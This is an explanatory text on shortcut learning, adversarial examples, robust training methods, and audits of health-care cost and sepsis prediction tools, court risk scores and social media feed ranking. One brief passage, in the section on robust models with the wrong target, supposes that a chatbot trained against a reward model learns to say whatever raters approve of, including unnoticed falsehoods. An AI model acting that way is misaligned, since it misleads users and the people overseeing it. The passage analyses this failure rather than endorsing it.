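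Testing a model at another hospital exposes only the shortcuts that stop working there. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models that had seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The positive and negative images in the training data came from different sources, and the models lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. The models relied partly on the text markers that show which side of the body is which, and swapping a marker between two images changed the predicted odds of COVID-19. They also relied on how patients were positioned, but this shortcut worked in the outside data too, so the outside test did not expose it.

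### Patterns that people can't see

Unlike hospital markers, some patterns that models rely on are not visible to people. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered in a way people hardly notice but that makes a model give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these errors often come from real patterns in the data that predict well but mean nothing to people. Many researchers had regarded such errors as bugs that better training would remove.

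In their definition, a feature is any number f(x) that one can calculate from an image x. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero.
- It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each image.

Suppose that y × f(x) averages 0.2 for a feature f, and that an invisible change to each photograph can lower it by 0.5. The feature is useful for ordinary photographs, but an attacker can bring the average down to −0.3 and make the feature point to the wrong category. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish it from a robust feature with the same average.

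To test whether models learn from such features, the researchers slightly altered each photograph in the ten-category CIFAR-10 collection until an ordinary model put it in a different category, then labelled it with that category. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". A new model trained only on these apparently mislabelled images classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a model trained on the original data. In a harder version, every photograph of a given category received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, yet accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The invisible changes must therefore have contained information that helps classify unaltered photographs.

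Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that attackers can also exploit plain errors. Nakkiran searched for image changes that fooled one model but not ten others trained from different seeds. The resulting images fooled the target model 98.6 per cent of the time. They fooled a newly trained model in the intended way 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for images from a standard attack. A model trained on Nakkiran's images learned nothing useful about real photographs. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted that such bugs exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They also said that fixing the bugs would not be enough while models still relied on non-robust features.

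Later work has questioned how real these features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them with other training methods, such as learning to fill in missing parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with non-robust features fell as low as 31 per cent of the accuracy with the original images, while with robust features it never fell below 79 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that suit one way of training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests instead that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

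In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that attacks exploit both bugs and features. They trained four more copies of each model from different seeds. If a change to an input also affected the other copies, they attributed it to a feature, meaning a pattern in the data. If it affected only the model under attack, they counted it as a bug. A sizeable share of successful weak attacks exploited bugs, while stronger attacks mostly exploited patterns in the data. This suggests that training from a new seed would replace the bugs with different ones but leave the patterns in place, so stability and robustness are separate problems here too.

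### Training for the worst group

One way to discourage shortcuts is to change what training minimises. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the cases into groups and, instead of the overall average, minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

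Researchers built a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A model that got all 56 wrong would lose 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy, so ordinary training does little to correct a model that relies on the background. Under the worst-group formula, those 56 images can determine the whole loss.

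The researchers also tested the method on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare, and on pairs of sentences, where the word "never" often signalled a contradiction. They stopped worst-group training early. The table compares its accuracy on new data with that of ordinary training with the usual settings.

| Task | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Worst-group training, average | Worst-group training, worst group |
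|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The new formula achieved much less without early stopping. Accuracy for the worst group stayed at 41.1 per cent on hair colour and barely rose on sentence pairs, although it reached 76.9 per cent on birds. A large network can memorise its training data, and then the loss is close to zero in every group, leaving nothing for the formula to improve. Early stopping prevents memorisation, but it isn't enough without the new formula. With ordinary training, it reduced accuracy for the worst group of birds to 6.7 per cent, because the model had not yet learned the exceptions.

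Newer comparisons support the method but show how much it depends on knowing the groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports significant gains over ordinary training when developers have correct group labels, and repeats the warning that success on a small group in training may not carry over to new cases. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that its own method achieved the highest worst-group accuracy on four image collections. The researchers used group labels to choose the best version of every model, even for methods that don't need the labels in training. This makes the comparison fair, but developers can't choose models that way for a group they haven't labeled.

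### Looking for relationships that hold everywhere

Worst-group training protects groups that are already in the data. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted models that work in environments the data don't contain. Their method, invariant risk minimization, needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for relationships that hold in all of them.

We can give medical names to the variables in one of their numerical examples. The severity of an infection (x) determines how ill a patient becomes (y), apart from some random variation, and doctors order more tests (z) for patients who are more ill. The variances of x and of the random part of y are each 10 in one hospital and 20 in a second. The best prediction of y from x alone is x in both hospitals, but the best prediction from z alone is 0.952z in the first and 0.976z in the second, so the relationship between tests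 and illness differs slightly between them.

Given both x and z, ordinary training puts more than 90 per cent of the weight on z, because the number of tests follows the illness more closely than the infection does. If a third hospital orders the same tests for everyone, the predictions will be badly wrong. Training to minimise the loss at the worst hospital wouldn't help. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the hospitals' losses, and any such average favours z here.

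Their practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

sum over environments e of: R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²

Φ is the model's prediction, w is a number that multiplies it, R_e is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a hospital could reduce its loss by scaling all the predictions up or down, the slope of its loss with respect to w is not zero and the penalty applies. A model that uses x avoids the penalty because its predictions need no rescaling at either hospital, but no single multiple of z suits both, so a model that uses z is penalized.

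The method can work only if the environments differ in the right way. If both hospitals ordered tests in exactly the same way and had similar patients, z would look as reliable as x. Even in the example, a developer would need a lot of data to tell 0.952 from 0.976. Arjovsky and colleagues supported the idea with what they call basic numerical simulations. This is weaker evidence than Sagawa and colleagues have for worst-group training, which they tested on real photographs and text.

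### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training prepares a model for small, deliberate changes to its inputs. It minimises the loss after the most damaging permitted change:

minimise over models: average over cases of (max over permitted changes δ of L(x + δ, y))

At each step, the algorithm searches for a change δ to each image that makes the current model's loss L as large as possible. It then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the altered images. A feature that an invisible change can reverse no longer lowers the loss, so the model learns to rely on other features.

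Adversarial training works much better than ordinary training against the attacks it prepares a model for. When Crawford and colleagues allowed each colour value in CIFAR-10 images to change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, an adversarially trained model still classified 61.6 per cent of the altered images correctly. Under the same limit, Nakkiran's standard attack succeeded against an ordinary model 99.6 per cent of the time.

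As a possible alternative, Ilyas and colleagues had used an adversarially trained model to filter non-robust features out of the data. They reported that ordinary training on the filtered data also produced a fairly robust model. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the resulting model got only 2.0 per cent of the altered images right, and they found that the filtered data still contained non-robust features. Li and colleagues had also found limited robustness when they used stronger attacks.

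Crawford and colleagues found that the protection breaks down once an attacker can make changes large enough to alter the patterns the model relies on. Engstrom and colleagues agree that small pixel changes are only a fraction of those a model should withstand. Adversarial training can also make a model worse at handling ordinary changes such as fog. Calling a model robust therefore means little unless we say which changes it can withstand.

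### The accuracy that robustness can cost

In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, worst-group training with early stopping reduced average accuracy by 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points. That is a good trade for the rare groups, which gained 12 to 47 points, but it may not be for the majority. The loss in average accuracy also depends on the method. In the bird task, a strong penalty on large parameters gave 84.6 per cent accuracy for the worst group and lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 points.

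Ilyas and colleagues describe a mathematical setting in which robust training must give up some accuracy, because it stops the model from using information that helps with ordinary inputs. They also describe a similar setting in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust model exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Which setting applies to a given task is an empirical question.

When the problem is underspecification, developers can gain robustness without losing accuracy, because some equally accurate models are more robust than others. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Copies of the model depended to different degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests staff had ordered, both of which partly reflect ward routine. The researchers trained a version without the time information, and it was just as accurate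 on the standard test. BiT did better than ResNet-50 on the standard test and on all five stress tests, but it needed hundreds of millions of extra images, so robustness can cost money even when it doesn't reduce accuracy.

Some of the accuracy that developers lose was never available to users. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Removing the marks would lower the model's test score, but patients who want a diagnosis before seeing a doctor don't have these marks.

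### Robust models with the wrong target

The argument for robustness assumes that the recorded answers, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", are what users want to know. If they aren't, a robust model can reliably predict the wrong quantity.

| | Fragile model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| **Right target** | A pneumonia detector that recognises hospitals and does worse at a new one | A bird classifier that works against both land and water |
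| **Wrong target** | A reward model that predicts raters' approval but becomes unreliable as training changes the chatbot's answers | An algorithm that accurately predicts the cost of patients' care when doctors need to know how ill they are |

Robustness can fix the pneumonia detector, because a version that ignored the hospital would do what users wanted. It can only partly fix the reward model. If the reward model's scores stayed accurate for unfamiliar answers, the kind of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured should begin later. But the chatbot would then learn more reliably to say whatever raters approve of, including falsehoods they don't notice.

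Making the cost algorithm more robust can't fix it, and could make things worse if more hospitals used it as a result. Similarly, a more robust version of a feed that maximises watch time would keep people up late in new countries too. Marklund and colleagues argued that the danger of a wrong objective comes from a system pursuing it competently.

Choosing the right target and making a model robust aren't always separate problems. Worst-group training changes the training objective, so if users want every group to be treated well, average accuracy was the wrong target and worst-group training partly corrects it. But it leaves the recorded answers unchanged. Applied to the cost algorithm, it would make cost predictions more accurate for the worst-served group, but doctors would still not know who was ill.

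D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those their training and testing enforce. Stress tests can close part of that gap, but only for requirements that someone has thought of and found a way to measure. Most stress tests also score a model against the same kind of recorded answer it learned from. The cost algorithm could therefore pass at every hospital in the country, and the mistake would appear only if someone compared its predictions with patients' health.

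## Audits of medical and legal prediction tools

An audit of a prediction tool starts with the scores the tool gave to real people. Researchers match each score with what later happened to that person, then check whether people with equal scores fared equally in whatever respect matters to the tool's users. For two groups A and B, a score R and a later outcome Y, the test is:

average Y of people in A with score R = average Y of people in B with score R

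To detect a wrong target, auditors have to choose an outcome Y other than the one the developers trained the tool to predict.

### A tool that predicted spending

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of them at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45 per cent.

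The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the manufacturer had trained the tool to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The tool based its predictions on the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their later costs and their medical records.

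The tool predicted patients' costs well but was a poor guide to how ill they were. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to have average costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

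Both results are possible because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

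Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, and a hospital selects everyone whose predicted annual cost is at least $8,000. A tool that predicts costs perfectly will select white patients with at least four conditions, but Black patients only if they have at least five. More accurate cost predictions can't close this gap, because spending per condition differs between the two groups.

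Collecting more data wouldn't help either. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose smile detector often fails on women and who fixes it by adding more photographs of women. A colleague tries the same remedy on a model that underrates female job applicants, but it doesn't work because the model learned from human ratings that were unfair to women, and the added ratings are unfair in the same way.

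To measure how the gap affected who qualified, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without it. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the tool was meant to predict, data that no real tool would have in advance. The result therefore shows how large the gap was, but a better tool would probably not close all of it.

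### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three models, changing only the target. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
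|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but all three did reasonably well on every measure. The model trained on chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, an effect of the choice of target that a developer might have missed by comparing only overall accuracy.

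Doctors made the final decision about many patients, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers then worked unpaid with the manufacturer on a version for future release. The 84 per cent reduction was measured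 on existing records, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients have since received extra care.

Cost had some justification as a target. The programme was partly meant to save money, and a Society of Actuaries review judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. Illness is also an imperfect target, because a hospital would ideally pick the patients whom the programme would help most, and some very ill patients may gain little from an extra appointment. That benefit is much harder to predict, because the hospital never sees how a patient in the programme would have fared without it.

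### A warning system for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that repeatedly scores every patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

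Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays but missed two-thirds of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Alerts for a random 18 per cent of stays would have missed 82 per cent of cases, so the model was only a little better than chance.

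Only 12 per cent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, and even that figure overstates its value, because doctors were already treating most of those who did. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly, or about one in every 38 patients flagged.

In a later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether the model could warn doctors of sepsis they did not already suspect. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9 per cent of which involved sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, such an order came before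 the patient met the formal criteria.

| Scores counted | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until doctors first seemed to suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the last row, 5 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so an alert issued before doctors acted provided essentially no information about who had sepsis.

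Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model was partly detecting the doctors' own suspicion, since its inputs included antibiotics. But its accuracy also fell because it had less data early on. The median number of laboratory and medication orders on record was 22 when doctors first acted, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also did worse on the earlier data, falling from 0.60 to 0.51. That is more than half of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47, so the lack of early data may matter more than the loss of signs that doctors were already suspicious.

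### Separating a wrong target from distribution shift

The first Epic model had both problems. Its target was wrong because, according to the University of Michigan researchers, Epic had trained it to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis, while hospitals most need warnings about the cases that clinicians overlook. Even at the three health systems that supplied the training data, a perfect version of this model would have flagged only the cases that clinicians recognised themselves.

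The model had learned from those three hospitals, but hundreds of others with different patients and routines used it, which caused distribution shift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Differences between hospitals don't explain all of that range. Kamran and colleagues got 0.47 when they counted only scores from before treatment, and 0.87 at the same hospital when they counted every score.

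We also cannot tell how much of the gap between Epic's reported accuracy and Michigan's 0.63 comes from each problem, because the Michigan researchers tested the model on new patients and used a definition of sepsis closer to the one that US health agencies use. Testing it at Michigan under Epic's original definition would have isolated the effect of the new hospital.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addresses both problems. Hospitals can tune the model on their own past patients, which should reduce distribution shift. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that the new version's prediction target is Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on signs of infection and failing organs.

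Wong, Currey and colleagues tested an updated proprietary sepsis prediction model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the health systems fairly, they set each one's alert threshold at the score that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

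| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (out of 100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version beat it at every one. The new version also held up much better, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors acted. Epic changed the type of model, the target and the tuning at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change helped most.

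Hospitals still needed different thresholds after local tuning. A threshold of 37, which caught 60 per cent of cases at Emory, would have caught fewer at Michigan, where the threshold had to be 14. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have on arrival than those that develop in hospital, which are more common at large specialist centres. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases met the criteria in the first hour, before the model had the blood count it needs for a reliable score. The researchers left those cases out, so the model's coverage is lower than the table suggests.

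False alarms are still common. For the AUCs in the table, a high score counted in the model's favor if it came at any point in a stay before sepsis began. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUCs fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and there were between 24 and 69 alerts for each case. That test is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on a new alert.

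The new target may also come too late. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, asked 153 clinicians to read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and say when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicted onset exactly would therefore prompt treatment later than these clinicians wanted. Because all eight patients had sepsis, the survey doesn't measure how many people without it would get unnecessary antibiotics if doctors always acted that early.

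Wong and colleagues' audit has a related limitation. They counted a patient as infected only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If doctors and the model missed a case and the patient was never treated, the model's low score would count as correct.

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

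### Risk scores in court

Hospitals used the spending tool and the sepsis model for their intended purposes. Deployment bias is Suresh and Guttag's term for a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people use it. Their example is a tool that estimates how likely someone is to commit a future crime. Some American courts have used such estimates to help decide the length of a sentence, which Suresh and Guttag call an "off-label" use.

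Even an accurate risk score estimates only whether a person will offend again, not how much punishment they deserve or whether another year in prison would make them less dangerous. A young defendant may get a high score largely because young people reoffend more often, although many judges would treat youth as a reason for leniency.

These tools can also have the wrong target. Courts want to know about future crime, but developers train the tools on arrests, and police arrest more people in neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily. Suresh and Guttag treat this as a separate problem, measurement bias. Better crime records would help, but wouldn't make the score a suitable guide to sentencing.

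A score's effect also depends on the judge who reads it. Kentucky has used some form of risk assessment in pretrial detention decisions since the 1970s, and a 2011 law made it mandatory. Supporters expected judges to release more low-risk defendants. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases and found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which discusses work by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, reports that risk assessment had little to no effect on incarceration rates in Kentucky or Virginia.

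Suresh and Guttag cite Stevenson's study as evidence that testing a tool in isolation gives people unrealistic expectations of it. In Kentucky, judges departed from the tool so often that its accuracy hardly mattered. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors followed the scores closely enough to preserve most of the scores' bias. An audit of predictions alone could not have anticipated either outcome. Kentucky already had risk scores before 2011, so Stevenson's study measures the effect of requiring judges to consider them, which may differ from the effect of introducing them for the first time.

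### Measuring a gap and measuring harm

Audits can measure the gap between what a tool predicts and what its users need, for example as one extra chronic illness at the same score, and show which patients it affects. Auditors with access to the training target, as Obermeyer and colleagues had, can also find the cause of the gap and test a remedy.

Measuring harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without the tool. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that the difference in blood sugar control between Black and white patients with the same score corresponds to a 30 per cent difference in the risk of death. This figure describes how much sicker the Black patients were, not how many deaths the tool caused. Doctors choosing patients without software might have enrolled more Black patients or fewer.

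The same gap in the evidence explains how Epic could defend its first sepsis model. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, from Becker's Hospital Review, a company spokesperson said that other organisations, using the model with different workflows, had published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. This is compatible with the audits, because an alert that gives a doctor no new information might still get a busy ward to give antibiotics sooner. Even a more accurate alert would achieve nothing if staff ignored it.

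Studies of what happens after an alert have had mixed results. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics with Epic's model. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised trial in an emergency department, led by Yasir Tarabichi, in which patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists received warnings. Wong and colleagues' own audit was not designed to measure deaths or other outcomes.

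A tool in use can also distort the records that auditors rely on. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, auditors will count the alert as a false alarm. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders may cause the patient to meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch to the new version, which suggests that the switch had little effect of this kind. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version, so none had a comparison group of patients whose doctors had received no alerts.

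## Audits and field experiments on social media feeds

People who audit social media feeds ask users what they want and compare the answers with what the feed shows. They rely on users' answers because they have no record of whether a post was worth reading, whereas researchers could check Epic's sepsis alerts against patients' outcomes.

### How predictions become a ranking

When someone opens a feed, a model estimates how likely that person is to respond to each available post in various ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter was predicting ten kinds of response in April 2023. They included retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

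score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(linger) × P(linger) + ...

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights. X (Twitter until 2023) has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026).

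Suppose a feed has two posts to rank and counts only likes and replies. The probabilities here are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 27 likes | Score if a reply counts as 1 like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 0.5% | 0.335 | 0.205 |
| A politician's insult to the user's party | 2% | 3% | 0.83 | 0.05 |

The insult ranks first when replies have the heavier weight, although the user is ten times as likely to like the photo. The order changes when a reply is worth 7.2 likes. More accurate predictions wouldn't help, because the predictions in this example are already right.

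### Facebook's new weights in 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced a new goal for the teams that build Facebook, "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). The feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands, and people would probably spend less time on the site.

Internal documents suggest a further motive. According to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, engagement had been declining, and Facebook drew up the plan quickly in December 2017. The local broadcaster KEYT's copy of the story lists the points under the new metric: 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment, and 15 for a reply to an event invitation. To help set these values, Facebook used experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments. It predicted from the results how many more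 original posts people would write if they got such feedback. The points therefore partly measured how well a response kept people posting, which is different from whether anyone was glad to have read the post.

Later that year Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. According to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, his examples included junk science and "extremely disturbing news", and staff felt "pressure to make bad content". The Wall Street Journal (2021), which obtained the documents, points out that BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its traffic and so had an interest in the matter. In 2019 Facebook's own researchers reported a similar complaint from political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India, which felt the change had forced them to be more negative to get a response.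 Newser adds that Facebook's leadership resisted proposed fixes because it feared they would reduce engagement.

Facebook replied that it had changed the ranking for its users' benefit, and Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen people's ties with one another. The expected drop in time spent supports this, since a company that cared only about time spent would have been unlikely to make the change. But Facebook could have been sincere about the goal and still picked a poor proxy for it, because a long quarrel under a post produces as many comments as a long conversation.

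The documents don't show how much the change altered what people saw. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* cites figures from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles about abortion, religion and guns had risen and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. The figures had no comparison group, and that year's turbulent American politics could also have contributed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) found that Facebook later made news much less visible.

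### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues' audit compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one, a comparison that the Facebook documents lack. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown them and hid those posts from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about each post.

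This design addresses an objection to earlier studies, that angry posts might fill a feed because the user chose to follow angry people. The chronological posts come from the accounts the user follows, so they already reflect that choice. The table shows how the algorithm's posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD).

| Users' answers | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
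| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wants to see posts like this | +0.06 |
| Wants to see posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |

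If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 means that a random post from the algorithm is angrier than a random chronological one about 63 per cent of the time. An effect of 0.06 corresponds to about 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if there were no difference. All the effects in the table are statistically significant. The results for the posts' content were similar when GPT-4 judged the posts in place of the users.

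Overall, the algorithm gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted than a chronological feed did. But a chronological feed is a weak baseline for a model with a long record of each user's behaviour, and on political posts it did better than the algorithm. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the algorithmic feed. We would expect this mismatch between behaviour and stated preferences under Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a reflective self. Defenders of revealed preference would say instead that people are embarrassed to admit they enjoy a political row, and the audit can't show which explanation is right.

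The study has other limits. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the researchers took only one snapshot of each feed. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed.

### Feeds ranked by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then worked out which posts each person would have seen if the feed had followed that person's answers. They gave a post 1 point if the person wanted posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty posts available. The posts in the resulting feed expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in the algorithm's feed.

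However, the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People's opinions of the two sides after reading did not differ significantly from those under the engagement ranking. A company that asked users what they wanted might therefore get a calmer but more one-sided feed.

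It is unclear how far this generalises, because the engagement algorithm had picked about half of the available posts. People might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool included them. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts reduced hostility sharply without the tilt towards the reader's own side.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) got a more mixed result in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a much smaller study of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and respond as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with them any more than with unreliable ones. One participant recalled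 liking a single conspiracy post and then getting many more that they didn't want.

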